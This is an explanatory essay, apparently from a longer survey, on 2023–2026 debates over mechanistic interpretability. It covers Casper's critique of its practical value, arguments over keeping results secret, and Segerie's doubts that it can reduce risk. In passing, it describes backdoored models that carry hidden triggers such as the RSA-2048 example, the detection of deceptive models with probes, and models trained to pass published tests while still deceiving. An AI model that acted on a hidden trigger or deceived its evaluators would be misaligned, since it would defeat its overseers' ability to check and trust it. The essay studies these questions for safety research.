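- control the model through guided edits, such as removing a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in it;
- replace a model that does a non-trivial task with something simpler, such as a short program or a decision tree.

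He also wanted researchers to use shared benchmarks, since people who invent a new test for each paper can pick one that makes their method look good. He had just helped build a benchmark that measured how well tools helped people discover trojans, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present.

To avoid cherry-picking, Casper looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. He found four and judged that none connected its method to anything of practical value. One team wrote that its maps of the important parts of an image were obviously better than those from other methods, but this was not obvious to Casper when he looked at them. Four papers are a tiny sample, though, and one was mainly theoretical work on a logical language for describing models. None belonged to the mechanistic branch,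 so Casper had to make his case against that branch separately.

### The biased classifier

In 2015, users found that a Google photo application had labelled many pictures of black people as gorillas. Casper built a parable on this case. Alice, a very skilled mechanistic interpretability researcher, works extremely hard on the model. She finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes an explanation with five kinds of evidence. Another researcher then edits the model as her explanation suggests, and it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices that it contains very few black people. He suggests collecting more representative pictures and retraining the model, which mostly fixes the problem.

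Casper argued that people should judge all methods by the same standard, and not give Alice credit for difficulty when Bob has the better repair. He even said that the word "interpretability" is of no fundamental importance to an engineer. Measuring accuracy, spotting a bias in the data and reverse-engineering a circuit are all ways of learning about a model, and he thought engineers should use whichever works.

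One commenter noted that Google had chosen neither repair. As of 2018, it had instead blocked its product from labeling anything a gorilla. If anything, this supports Casper's argument, because the company used the crudest method available.

Another reader compared interpretability to early electric cars, which were promising but otherwise worse than petrol cars. People judged those cars leniently, and that now looks wise. This is a fair objection to Casper's parable, because he chose to make Alice fail, and he acknowledged that her work might lead to something later. But interpretability had no measure of progress comparable to the range and price of electric cars, which buyers could watch improve. That lack was a large part of Casper's complaint.

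Bob's method also needs a fault that shows up in the data. Casper gave Filan an example of one that would not, which he credited to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that factoring it is thought to be practically impossible. Testers could not produce that input, but somebody who could read the model's internals might find the part that checks for it. Casper knew of only two approaches that might catch such a model, mechanistic interpretability and latent adversarial training. In the second, engineers disturb a model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour and then train the model out of it. He didn't think this justified giving mechanistic work special treatment everywhere, because AI can do immense harm without deceiving anyone.

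### Choosing the best examples

Casper made four charges against mechanistic interpretability, and thought that at least one applied to each paper he discussed. He directed the charge of cherry-picking mainly at Olah's early work. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah and two colleagues at Google, explained how to generate images that excite a neuron, and opened with some strikingly clear examples. Casper told readers to compare these with random examples from OpenAI Microscope, an online catalogue of such images. The Microscope images he reproduced were much less clear, and in his experience they were typical.

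He also objected to how the article interpreted a single neuron. Olah and his co-authors generated images for it and saw cats, foxes and car bonnets, although to Casper the bonnets looked more like pool tables. They then supported their interpretation with photographs that strongly activated the neuron. Casper asked why anyone needed the generated images if the photographs were used to check them. In 2020, Borowski and colleagues had asked people to predict how neurons would respond, and people did better with photographs than with generated images.

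A commenter replied that *Feature Visualization* had already answered this. Several neurons can fire on largely the same photographs, and a generated image can show which aspect of those photographs each neuron responds to. Casper accepted that the images add something to dataset examples, but he still thought a test on a real task would have made a much stronger case than a set of illustrations.

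Circuits gave researchers even more to choose from. A network with only 100 weights has about 10³⁰ subsets of weights, and real networks have millions of weights or more. Someone who looks for a subset with a neat explanation can probably find one. Casper criticised *Zoom In* for presenting selected circuits without correcting for the number of possible circuits, and called this an unacceptable standard for work promoted as a way to keep people safe. He also worried that judging methods by their best results would lead researchers to improve the best case, when safety depends on the average or worst case.

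The curve detectors in *Zoom In* hold up fairly well against this criticism, since Olah's team had set the weights of a new detector by hand and found that it worked. Casper agreed that this work and the papers that followed had made a thorough case, but he added that the task they explained, detecting curves, was very simple.

### Tasks with answers people already knew

Casper thought that nearly all the celebrated results had this problem. Nick Cammarata and colleagues had shown that a network detects curves by first detecting edges, as one would expect. Casper pointed out that induction heads do a job simple enough for a machine with only two states. Nanda and colleagues had explained a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock.

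A person could write a short program for any of these tasks, and Casper argued that this made them poor tests. People use neural networks for problems that they cannot solve by writing a program. A researcher who already knows a simple solution also has an unrealistic advantage, because they can easily guess what the network might be doing. Casper expected failures of advanced AI in high-stakes settings to have more complicated causes, and thought that explaining a toy network would be little preparation for finding them.

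Casper's most detailed example came from Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), who studied how GPT-2 small, a real language model, completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. They proposed that the model lists the names in the sentence, removes any that appear twice, and outputs the one that is left, which is Mary. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both appear twice, so the proposed rule gives Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly answered Charlie.

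The model must therefore have some way of finding the answer that isn't covered by the rule. One sentence shows how much the choice of sentences mattered, though it doesn't show that Wang's circuit is wrong for the sentences his team studied. Casper also raised the more worrying possibility that a researcher who cuts a network down until only a useful circuit remains may have made something that performs the task, rather than found the part that the whole network uses. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that one can get a network to do a task just by deleting the weights that do not help.

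One weakness of the argument about simple programs is that a network may solve a simple task in a way no programmer would, as Nanda's network did by turning numbers into rotations around a circle. Complicated models can also contain simple parts, such as induction heads. And it is unclear whether a dangerous fault has to be complicated, since a trojan can have a very simple trigger. Casper himself used trojans to test tools.

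Casper had a stronger case when he asked how researchers picked their tasks. None of the papers explained this or argued that its task mattered especially for safety. A team that tries several tasks and reports only the one that worked will look more successful than it was. Commenting as scasper on other research, about how a language model chooses between "a" and "an", he asked why the researchers had not studied "this" and "that" instead. He noted that the result could have come from searching through similar simple tasks. He later set two reverse-engineering challenges so that researchers would have to explain networks whose tasks they had not chosen.

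### The cost in expert labour

Simple tasks also hid how much work the methods needed. Casper divided mechanistic interpretability into two parts, coming up with a hypothesis about the algorithm inside a network and then checking it. He thought researchers were making progress on checking, for example with Redwood's causal scrubbing. But human experts were still producing the hypotheses, with great effort, for networks far smaller than the ones that worried them.

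Casper expected that generating hypotheses would be hard to automate because computer scientists had long worked on very similar problems, all of them difficult. Writing a program from a description of its task is called program synthesis, and working one out from examples of inputs and outputs is called program induction. Starting from the network's weights is more like translating a program from one language into another. He concluded that automating hypothesis generation was the only kind of mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise.

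Filan questioned the comparison because an interpretability researcher has the task, the examples and the weights, which might make the problem easier than any of the three on its own. He also suggested aiming for less than a complete translation. Type checkers catch certain kinds of mistake in code without explaining everything the code does, and an equivalent for neural networks might flag the parts that deserve a closer look. Casper liked the idea but knew of hardly any examples, so he would not say how confident he was in it.

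A commenter on the sequence thought that full automation was too high a standard, because people are useful for generating hypotheses. The commenter cared more about how human work grows with the size of the network, and hoped it would stay constant or grow logarithmically. With logarithmic growth, going from a million weights to a trillion would only double the work, while work proportional to network size would grow a millionfold. Another reader answered that full automation would still be best, because it would let researchers try ideas faster.

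The commenter's standard seems more sensible, although in early 2023 nobody had shown that mechanistic work could meet it. Later that year Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions of dictionary features, which removed some of the human labour. But describing what activates a feature is much easier than working out an algorithm, so this was only a start on the problem Casper had in mind.

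### Nothing that beat the alternatives

Casper named the sequence after its charge that mechanistic interpretability had failed to produce competitive tools for real problems. If it was a good way to tackle alignment, he asked, shouldn't it be having some success with applications? As an example of how researchers avoided the question, he cited the rating of neurons in *Softmax Linear Units*, which he called a textbook case of evaluation by intuition because the team did not test whether the raters' hypotheses were useful for anything.

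He then asked readers how impressed they would be by news that researchers studying circuits had achieved several results, all of which people had already achieved with other methods. One was taking apart an image generator and repurposing it so that users could control what it drew. The others were finding and removing neurons responsible for biases, labelling the kinds of input on which a network tends to fail, greatly reducing a network's errors in a high-stakes setting, finding hundreds of attacks that work by pasting one picture into another, and rediscovering planted trojans.

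The thought experiment is persuasive about double standards, but it depends on which achievements are listed. Casper told Filan that he had collected 21 or 22 papers with results that engineers ought to care about, most of them by people outside the AI safety interpretability community. He described the list as subjective, arbitrary and incomplete. The list also draws on a literature much larger than the safety community's, so one would expect outsiders to have written most of the papers on it.

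Some researchers hoped instead to use interpretability to verify that a model would always or never do something. Olah, for example, wrote of showing that a model will never lie. Casper doubted that interpretability would get very far with this. Tiny changes to an input, often too small for a person to see, regularly make networks behave in unexpected ways, and a claim about what a model will always or never do has to hold for those altered inputs too. Other researchers had spent years trying to prove formal guarantees about neural networks, and their methods had not entered mainstream engineering either.

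### What Casper conceded

Casper wanted exploratory research to continue, and wrote that engineers play with toy models all the time, but he objected that it took up most of the effort. He asked researchers to be open about when they were exploring, and to be able to explain how the work could plausibly lead to something practical. If that explanation relied on a step that nobody was working on, he suggested that perhaps somebody should work on it.

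When Filan asked why he put so much weight on engineering, he gave three reasons. Very capable AI might arrive soon, so people might need the tools quickly. The field already focused heavily on basic understanding, and he wanted to make it more balanced. Applications also give researchers evidence of whether they are making progress, which is hard to get when they are only exploring. He admitted that he had no argument in principle against basic science leading to safety, but he hadn't seen remarkable progress from it since about 2017, when people were already saying much the same things.

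He praised several of the papers he criticised. The work on curves and modular addition left little plausible doubt about how those networks worked, and Wang's team had run good tests by disabling parts of the model. Their circuit came closest to the kind of result he wanted, because disabling it harmed the model's performance on the task, though some of that performance remained unexplained. He thought all the papers made fairly compelling cases for their explanations but should have gone further, perhaps by debugging a model or planting a hidden behaviour in one.

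His demand was also more modest than the word "engineering" may suggest. In the comments, scasper explained that he was thinking of fairly simple debugging, not big advances in AI performance. A field could meet that standard without solving alignment, which makes its failure to do so more telling. In May 2024 he was still judging researchers by specific results. He had made ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, and when it came out, he wrote in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024) that its experiments were brilliant but that the paper had fallen short of his expectations.

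### The same demand in 2026

By then more people inside the field were making similar demands. Christopher Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) described an awkward time when success stories were multiplying quickly while outsiders ranged from sceptical to dismissive. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, argued that the field lacked a standard for judging whether its methods were useful more than it lacked methods.

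They call work actionable if its insights guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability, where an action is a decision that people would not otherwise have made. They then ask how precisely the work specifies the action, and how good the evidence is that the action helps. Early studies of circuits score low on both because they don't specify a particular action. A detailed but untested proposal for improving training scores high on precision and low on evidence. Some methods of model editing, which change what a model does by altering selected weights, score high on both.

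Orgad and colleagues cite Casper on the harm done by weak evaluation and use his image of grading on a curve. They want researchers to compare their tools with prompting (changing the instructions given to a model) and fine-tuning (training it further). They also want a tool to work in more than one setting and leave the model's other abilities intact. They say researchers had been slow to do this because reviewers accept papers that present new methods without asking for an application, and may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer.

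They are more optimistic than Casper was, partly because they count more things as success. A radiologist who learns that a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features can better judge whether to trust it, even if nobody changes the model. Their examples include chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and taught to grandmasters. They acknowledge that such cases are a small fraction of the literature and defend exploratory work as essential.

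Orgad and colleagues' definition of "actionable" is also easier to satisfy than Casper's standard. A finding can be actionable because it led somebody to a decision, even if a simpler method would have led to an equally good one. They bring in the comparison with simpler methods only later, when they discuss how to measure success. There they concede that, for many lines of research, the field still has no decisive evidence that its methods outperform the alternatives with minimal extra effort.

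## The view that some interpretability results should not be published

Casper complained that engineers had little use for interpretability tools. Other people in AI safety worried that if the tools became useful, engineers could also use them to make AI more powerful. Safety researchers call this kind of unintended help a capabilities externality. In spring 2023, they argued about whether it was a reason to keep some interpretability results private.

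Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, set out the worry in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He was not hostile to the field. He thought interpretability was some of the best research that a large number of people could do in small steps. His argument was about what would happen if they did it well:

1. The field was probably not yet close to any insight that would make AI much more capable.
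2. It needed to grow, and secrecy would get in the way of that.
3. To make a real difference to the risk, researchers would have to understand AI systems far better than they did.
4. On the way to that understanding, they would start to stumble on serious capability improvements, and this would happen before they knew enough to prevent a disaster.
5. They would therefore have to start working in private before they got that far.

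In 2023, Soares wanted a network of people from different organisations who would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance AI. He was not asking everyone to stop publishing. He also thought anyone who cared about secrecy should worry about openly published capabilities research long before interpretability research. He admitted that he had no good solution, but said he wanted to keep it acceptable to say that publishing interpretability research has a downside.

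The argument depends on the fourth step, which Soares offered as a guess. Even someone who accepts it needs a way to tell when the dangerous insights are near, and Soares gave no warning signs. Without them, researchers could stop publishing so early that they stunt the field, or so late that the dangerous insights are already public.

### How a finding could speed up AI

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) tried to turn the worry into advice researchers could follow. Chan later recalled in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that their discussion began when people on Twitter became worried about H3, a new language-model architecture that seemed to have come out of interpretability work.

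Hobbhahn and Chan started with the reasons to publish. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, and people can't build on work they haven't seen. Newcomers seldom receive private documents. Academics need publications for their careers, and organisations need publications for funders to take them seriously. Conference papers attract researchers who did not know the field existed. Authors also check their work more carefully when they expect strangers to read it. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that publishing is good unless a result advances capabilities more than alignment, which is often hard to predict.

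They described three ways in which a result might advance capabilities:

- It could improve models directly, for instance if a change that made a network easier to read also made it more capable. They knew of no case. The nearest was SoLU, which made some neurons easier to read at almost no cost in performance.
- It could give somebody else an idea. Two recent capabilities papers had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this.
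- It could speed up other people's experiments. An engineer who could reliably check whether a model had learned a concept would need fewer attempts to teach it.

By 2023, interpretability research had contributed little to AI capabilities. Most advances in AI had come from broad ideas and trial and error, without any detailed understanding of networks. Hobbhahn and Chan did not find this very reassuring. They expected a tool's usefulness for capabilities to be roughly proportional to its usefulness for alignment, so interpretability might have been harmless so far only because it did not yet work well.

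They also thought that a few findings would account for most of the effects, as the original transformer paper had. This makes a researcher's own record a poor guide to whether the next finding will be harmful. If, for illustration, one finding in a hundred did nearly all the damage, someone who published five findings at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of publishing only harmless ones, and would learn almost nothing about the next. But the benefits may be concentrated in the same way, as Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged, so withholding the rare important result could lose most of the good that the field would ever do.

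### From a private document to a conference

Hobbhahn and Chan's answer was to choose the audience for each result. They listed four levels of release, in order of increasing effort and readership:

1. A private document sent to a small circle of people whom the researcher trusts to keep it confidential.
2. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment.
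3. A paper on a public preprint server, which academics treat as the minimum for research.
4. A paper at a major conference, which reaches the widest and most mixed readership.

The order is only approximate. For example, Nanda's work on modular addition spread widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral. A release also cannot be undone, since somebody will have saved a copy of anything that appears online. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore advised caution by default, and told junior researchers who were unsure to ask someone more senior. They did not want beginners to agonise, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

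The scheme works better for some results than for others. Hobbhahn and Chan rated finding another circuit as very low risk, so a researcher who found the circuit that a small model uses to match brackets could send the result to a conference. A capabilities engineer would learn little from it, since everyone knew that models could match brackets. But the induction head was also a circuit, and it had inspired the two capabilities papers. It differed from most circuits because Olsson and colleagues had tied it to in-context learning, which matters in every large language model. Researchers therefore have to consider how much of a model's ability a circuit might explain, as well as what type of result it is.

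A probing method detects whether a network represents something, usually by training a simple classifier on its activations. Hobbhahn and Chan thought such methods carried less risk than basic insights, because probes seldom suggest a new architecture. Probes could still speed up experiments in the way Hobbhahn and Chan had described. Publishing a probe for deception carries a further risk, which they discussed elsewhere in the post as leaking the alignment test set. If developers train their models against a published test, the models may pass it and still deceive people in ways nobody thought to test for. A sensible compromise would be to publish the general method and hold back some of the tests, which fits their advice to keep some evaluations in reserve.

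Whether to publish a general account of superposition is hard to decide. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a breakthrough on superposition might greatly improve people's understanding of language models, but might also lead to transformers that need a tenth of the computing power. Under their scheme, the researcher would first show such a result to a few trusted people. They thought a sparse coding scheme (the family that includes sparse autoencoders) was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight that let people decode features everywhere in a transformer.

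Caution would also hinder research most here. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI were among those who reproduced Anthropic's toy model of superposition. Both companies were building frontier AI, so a group chosen to keep results away from capabilities work might well have excluded them. Cunningham's team also built on openly published work. The 2025 paper by Liu, Liu and Gore on superposition and model size seems close to the kind of result that Hobbhahn and Chan would have circulated privately first, but it was released publicly like any other paper.

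### What other researchers thought

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several people for their opinions and published them with the post. One contributor, who signed only as Richard, thought that publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work was straightforwardly good. He suspected that people who objected were following a moral rule more than weighing consequences, and he said that even by that standard there were bigger priorities, such as the effective altruism movement's relationship with AI companies.

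Casper doubted that the question should single out interpretability, since any basic machine learning research might carry the same risk. He thought mechanistic work might matter little for either safety or capabilities, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, was already changing the world. His advice was often to avoid research that would be too risky to publish. If people did pursue it, he thought they should have no financial stake in the results.

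Nanda agreed that choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish the results. He wanted a large field in which people gained status by understanding models, and said he would be sad if they gained it by making models better. He considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard because a large field would include academics excited about capabilities. He still asked, more narrowly, whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He expected the benefits of superposition research to clearly outweigh whatever it contributed to capabilities.

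Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, was much more worried. He wanted people to set up ways of sharing sensitive results before they needed them, starting with confidentiality agreements that relied on honour instead of law. He feared that otherwise they would lose time on this near the end, when delays would do the most harm. Soares repeated his wish for a large community that shared its research internally and kept it from everyone else.

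Nanda and Soares both wanted interpretability research to thrive and thought its success would also advance AI capabilities. They disagreed about whether anyone could address the indirect effects. Nanda thought these were so hard to track that trying would mostly paralyse people. Soares thought researchers would eventually have to address them.

### Could Anthropic's team be judged apart from the company?

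One commenter argued that publishing was bound to help safety relatively more, because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities. The commenter also thought that people who had decided not to work on capabilities could probably stop worrying about side effects. A critic replied that most interpretability researchers had made no such decision, since Anthropic published more interpretability research than anyone else and was plainly trying to build more capable AI.

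The first reader asked why Anthropic should count as a single unit when its interpretability team was not aiming at capabilities. The critic answered that an organisation's incentives usually predict behaviour better than a team's intentions do, and guessed that the team was under a lot of pressure to help the rest of the company. Another commenter said they would be surprised by direct pressure, such as managers setting targets, and thought the company was more likely to influence the team through hiring and culture. The critic then described a milder pressure, in which people want to impress their colleagues, who are most excited by better AI.

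Nobody in this exchange offered evidence from inside the team, but the critic and the other reader did look for something they could measure. The critic claimed that machine-learning engineers learned a lot from Olah's articles, and the two negotiated odds for a bet on whether an Olah piece would make the list in a survey of the ten best things to read to become a better engineer. The critic wanted two-to-one odds to bet that one would. The other reader would have bet against it at even odds and thought the real odds were nearer four to one against.

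Researchers' motives don't determine how others use a paper after its release. As the critic pointed out, many of the physicists who studied nuclear fission were not working on weapons. An engineer at a rival company can use a finding about attention heads whatever the researchers intended. The team's independence matters when deciding what to withhold, because Anthropic could use an unpublished insight in its own models while its competitors could not. Soares's network was meant to prevent this by having its members promise not to use their results for capabilities at all.

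### One path of discovery

Bushnaq gave the strongest reason for believing Soares's fourth step. He thought that to align AI systems and detect deception, people would probably need to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by hand in the programming language C, without any training procedure. He saw little sign that existing architectures, which people had found largely by guesswork, were close to the best possible with the same hardware and data, so anyone who could write a language model by hand would probably see how to build a much better one.

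A commenter on the post made the same case with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and concluded more generally that there is only one tech tree. The theory of neural networks won't divide into a branch for building strong AI and a branch for aiming it, the commenter argued, just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide neatly into a branch for bombs and a branch for reactors. Some insights might help one purpose a little more than the other, but researchers would often learn which only years after publishing. If that is right, it is a serious problem for graded release, which relies on researchers assessing a result before they release it.

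Casper pointed out that methods for making networks easier to interpret usually make them worse at their tasks, which looks like evidence against this view. His examples included disentanglement, compression and forcing a network's information through a narrow bottleneck. He noted exceptions, such as model editing and some architectures. He also suggested that this kind of work might be especially important to publish.

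The two claims are compatible, because Casper was talking about how well models perform, while Bushnaq was concerned with what people learn from studying them. A network constrained to be readable may perform badly and still teach its makers something about how networks work that they can use in an unconstrained one. Casper's evidence makes it less likely that interpretability will improve models directly, but it has little bearing on whether a finding will give somebody else an idea, which is how induction heads had their effect.

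Bushnaq's claim has a different weakness. It was almost impossible to test in 2023, because he attributed both the lack of harm and the lack of benefit to interpretability still being very bad. The claim also depends on his very high standard for how much understanding safety needs. If an auditor can catch a deceptive model with one well-chosen probe, safety doesn't require the ability to write GPT-2 by hand, and the useful discovery may come well before the dangerous ones. The nuclear comparison allows for this too. Bombs and reactors share their physics, but a commenter recalled that physicists had withheld a particular result, about a material for slowing neutrons, while most of physics stayed open.

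Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that even if understanding AI makes it more capable, a world where AI improves through understanding could be safer than one where it improves through scale and guesswork. But they acknowledged that other engineers would soon modify the readable designs by trial and error until they were no longer readable.

One commenter made a related argument by quoting the writer 1a3orn, who thought people underestimated the harm of secrecy because they imagined interpretability as a theory that a single big insight would complete. If it is more like a set of software tools, 1a3orn argued, it will improve because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. Looking five years ahead, 1a3orn preferred a world where capabilities had arrived six months sooner but everyone could easily look inside their models, and did. Someone replied in the thread that people could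 build an advanced AI out of well-understood parts and still not understand the AI.

James Payor, who argued for secrecy in the same thread, thought that Anthropic's work on transformer circuits was great but that publishing it had probably been harmful. It seemed to him that every gain in understanding helped somebody build a larger or more complicated network, which offset the gain. He wanted to recruit people through invitation-only workshops instead of public attention. He could not say how a trusted group would work beyond a single organisation, though he wondered about a version of LessWrong where authors chose their readers. Another commenter, who had students at the University of Melbourne, disagreed, arguing that academics would publish something anyway, so it was better to draw them into interpretability than to leave them writing ordinary capabilities papers.

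### Keeping secrets

One company, Conjecture, had already written rules for this. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Staff had to classify each project as secret, private or public. They could discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, and a private one only with named groups, such as another safety laboratory. Any new project that might conceivably lead to capabilities progress had to start as secret. Every member of a private project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree before anything from it could be published. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior managers, would lose their job.

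In addition to covering discoveries, the rules barred staff from letting outsiders learn that Conjecture was interested in a published technique for training networks faster, because its interest might draw attention to the technique.

Conjecture used a calculation to justify sharing secrets with so few people. If each person who knows a secret has probability p of keeping it, independently of the others, the probability that all n people keep it is pⁿ. For a company of 30, that is 74 per cent if p is 99 per cent, 21 per cent if p is 95 per cent, and 4 per cent if p is 90 per cent.

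The same arithmetic is a problem for Soares's network, which he wanted to be large and to share freely. With 300 members who were each 99 per cent reliable, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of no leak. A leak might do less harm than this suggests, because one leaked result need not expose the rest and an old secret may no longer matter. Conjecture's remedy was to split information up by project, so that perhaps five people knew any one secret, but this gives up the free sharing that was the point of the network. Conjecture recognised the drawbacks of secrecy, and its policy describes 99 per cent of ideas as "brain food", valuable only because people share them. It also kept publishing about interpretability, including its survey of the field that November.

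In *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*, NicholasKross (May 2023) considers an extreme case of secrecy, a laboratory that studies only interpretability and never publishes its results. If the laboratory trains its own large models, it is likely to advance capabilities. If it works only on existing models, it still produces knowledge that would speed up capabilities once trusted partners had it. If it shares results with leading AI companies, they will probably use them to get more out of their models. If it never shares anything, nobody benefits and its donors have wasted their money.

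To avoid this dilemma, NicholasKross proposed judging work by whether it gives people control. By this rule, a more detailed picture of an AI's thoughts is dangerous if it comes without a reliable way to change them, while work that helps people steer the AI is less dangerous. But a model people can steer is also a better product. Nanda had already said that using interpretability to make systems more steerable would easily boost both capabilities and alignment, though he thought it important to try. The rule would also classify most circuits research as dangerous, although Hobbhahn and Chan considered it the safest kind. NicholasKross offered little evidence of harm and conceded that people seemed to ignore most interpretability work or find it not very useful in practice. The dilemma of the sealed laboratory would apply to almost any safety research that taught people something about AI,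 so it gives little reason to single out interpretability.

### What people went on to publish

In March 2023, someone on LessWrong asked *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?* Most of the answers were vague recollections. One person thought that MIRI did not publish by default, and had heard that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was once developing a policy. The only firm answer was a quotation from Olah, who had written that Anthropic did not consider any whole area of research safe to publish. It weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and had a formal review procedure for difficult cases. He did not think it would be responsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regarded as safe.

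This procedure allowed a lot of publishing. After *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, Anthropic published a collection of small updates on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* in each of the first three months of 2024. In 2025, it published a long study of the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it was selling at the time. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic or anyone else withheld, because results that are successfully kept secret leave no public record. But they can see that open publication remained normal for a wide range of results, including methods for analyzing the inner workings of commercial models.

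Nanda, Casper and other researchers from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, METR and several universities also made public a shared agenda for the field's future work, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They posted it as a preprint in January and published it in a journal in September, after review on a public website. These were the third and fourth levels of Hobbhahn and Chan's scale.

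Even Bushnaq posted openly in January and February 2025, sharing work on splitting a network's weights into simpler parts, an argument that the study of activations might be doomed, and a sketch of a mathematical proof. He may not have changed his mind. He had argued that weak interpretability is safe to share but strong interpretability is not, and someone who thinks a leading approach may be doomed presumably doesn't think the field is strong yet.

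By 2025, the more common worry was that interpretability would arrive too late. Amodei wrote that year that AI was ahead of efforts to understand it and advancing very quickly, so interpretability researchers had to move fast. He feared that AI would become very powerful before they understood it, whereas Soares had feared that they would reach dangerous insights before they knew how to make AI safe. Secrecy would make the outcome Amodei feared more likely by slowing the researchers down.

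Some researchers had also come to see improving models as a reason to do interpretability research. Potts defended the field partly by arguing that years of studying attention mechanisms had led to fundamental improvements in models, although much of that analysis was informal and unlike most interpretability research. He urged his colleagues to look for methods with a clear path from analysing a model to improving it, a path that Hobbhahn and Chan had listed as a risk.

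## The view that interpretability had no workable route to lower risk

Soares thought interpretability was valuable research that might become dangerous if it went well. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie doubted that even successful interpretability research would do much for safety. Segerie taught AI safety courses in France and had steered many students towards interpretability, but he struggled to answer when someone at a talk he gave on it asked what the point was. In August 2023 he published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, in which he went through Nanda's list and rejected nearly every entry. He was writing about large models like GPT, and he warned that he had deliberately overstated some claims so that readers would argue with them.

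### A more direct method for each purpose

Segerie claimed that whatever people want to achieve with interpretability, they can probably achieve better without it. One of Nanda's entries was that interpretability might help people predict future systems, and his example was the sudden improvement in in-context learning as induction heads form. Segerie replied that researchers had noticed this improvement through ordinary measurements, by tracking the model's loss during training and testing whether it could copy random sequences of tokens. By looking inside the model, they learned only that induction heads appeared at the same time. Researchers had also discovered grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples, before anyone used interpretability to explain it. Segerie thought people would learn more about future systems by reading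 the latest conference papers.

He was right about how people noticed the improvement, but the explanation does allow a very modest prediction of the kind Nanda wanted. The mechanism needs two attention layers, so a model with one layer will never develop it.

Segerie made the same argument about auditing. Auditors prompt a model and examine its behavior. Interpretability had not helped anyone find the prompts that bypass GPT's safeguards, and he did not see how an auditor would use it on GPT-4. He gave the same answer to Nanda's hope that interpretability would shape industry norms and regulation, citing a survey in which experts considered 50 statements about what AI companies should do, none of which mentioned interpretability.

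Another proposed benefit was that developers would trust one another more if they could inspect one another's models. Segerie thought people who wanted more cooperation should work on governance and on persuading experts. He believed the public statement on AI risk that many researchers signed that year had already done more for cooperation than interpretability probably ever would.

Segerie also applied this test to research that Casper had praised. Bau and colleagues had found the parts of an image generator that drew trees. When they disabled these parts, the trees disappeared from its pictures of churches. A developer might use the method to stop a generator from producing pornography, but Segerie asked why anyone would train it on pornography to begin with.

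Research that is second best for many purposes can still be worth doing, because progress on it helps with all of them. Segerie disagreed, arguing that people who pursue many goals at once serve each of them badly. His comparison also assumes that we can learn what matters about a model from its behaviour. Advocates doubted this for deceptive alignment, although Segerie thought interpretability was also far from being able to detect a deceptive model.

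### Why a list of features might not help

Segerie was especially confident that enumerative safety, the plan to check a complete list of a model's features, was doomed from the start.

His main objection was that danger is not a property of a single feature. If a feature responds to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. He compared features to atoms, since it is hard to tell from individual atoms whether the molecule they form is poisonous. Part of what makes a system dangerous may also lie outside the network. For example, a model might have a simple rule to look up a recipe and follow it, and the harm would then depend on the recipe.

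Segerie also complained that nobody had defined "feature" properly, and that superposition was still a hypothesis three years after the *Distill* articles. If the hypothesis was true, an auditor would have to check sets of neurons or even every direction in the activations. Doing this by brute force would be hopeless, since the 512 neurons in the one-layer model that Anthropic studied that autumn have about 10¹⁵⁴ possible subsets.

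Finally, he argued that the properties people fear are high-level abilities, such as hacking, flattering users or understanding its own situation in the case of a model. A model's awareness of its situation would probably draw on features for the date, its location and what its users need. None of these features is sinister, and removing them would make the model less useful. Researchers had already built several tools to label the neurons of vision models automatically, and he saw no sign that the labels had changed how people made those models safer.

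A method that reliably extracted features would solve some of these problems. An auditor could work from a list of features instead of searching every direction. The vague definition of a feature would also matter less, just as biologists learned a great deal about genes and species while still arguing over what those words meant. But even with a perfect list, the auditor would not know which features were dangerous, or how harmless ones combined into an ability to hack.

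Anthropic's team had partly anticipated this objection, since they hoped to show only that features for deception play no part in certain circuits. Segerie called this the same strategy with circuits in place of features. His dismissal seems too quick, because a circuit is a combination of features, and he had said the danger lay in combinations. The number of combinations is still a problem. A million features form about 500 billion pairs and 167 quadrillion groups of three, so an auditor would need some way to narrow the search, such as the families of related features that Olah hoped to find.

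### What success would look like

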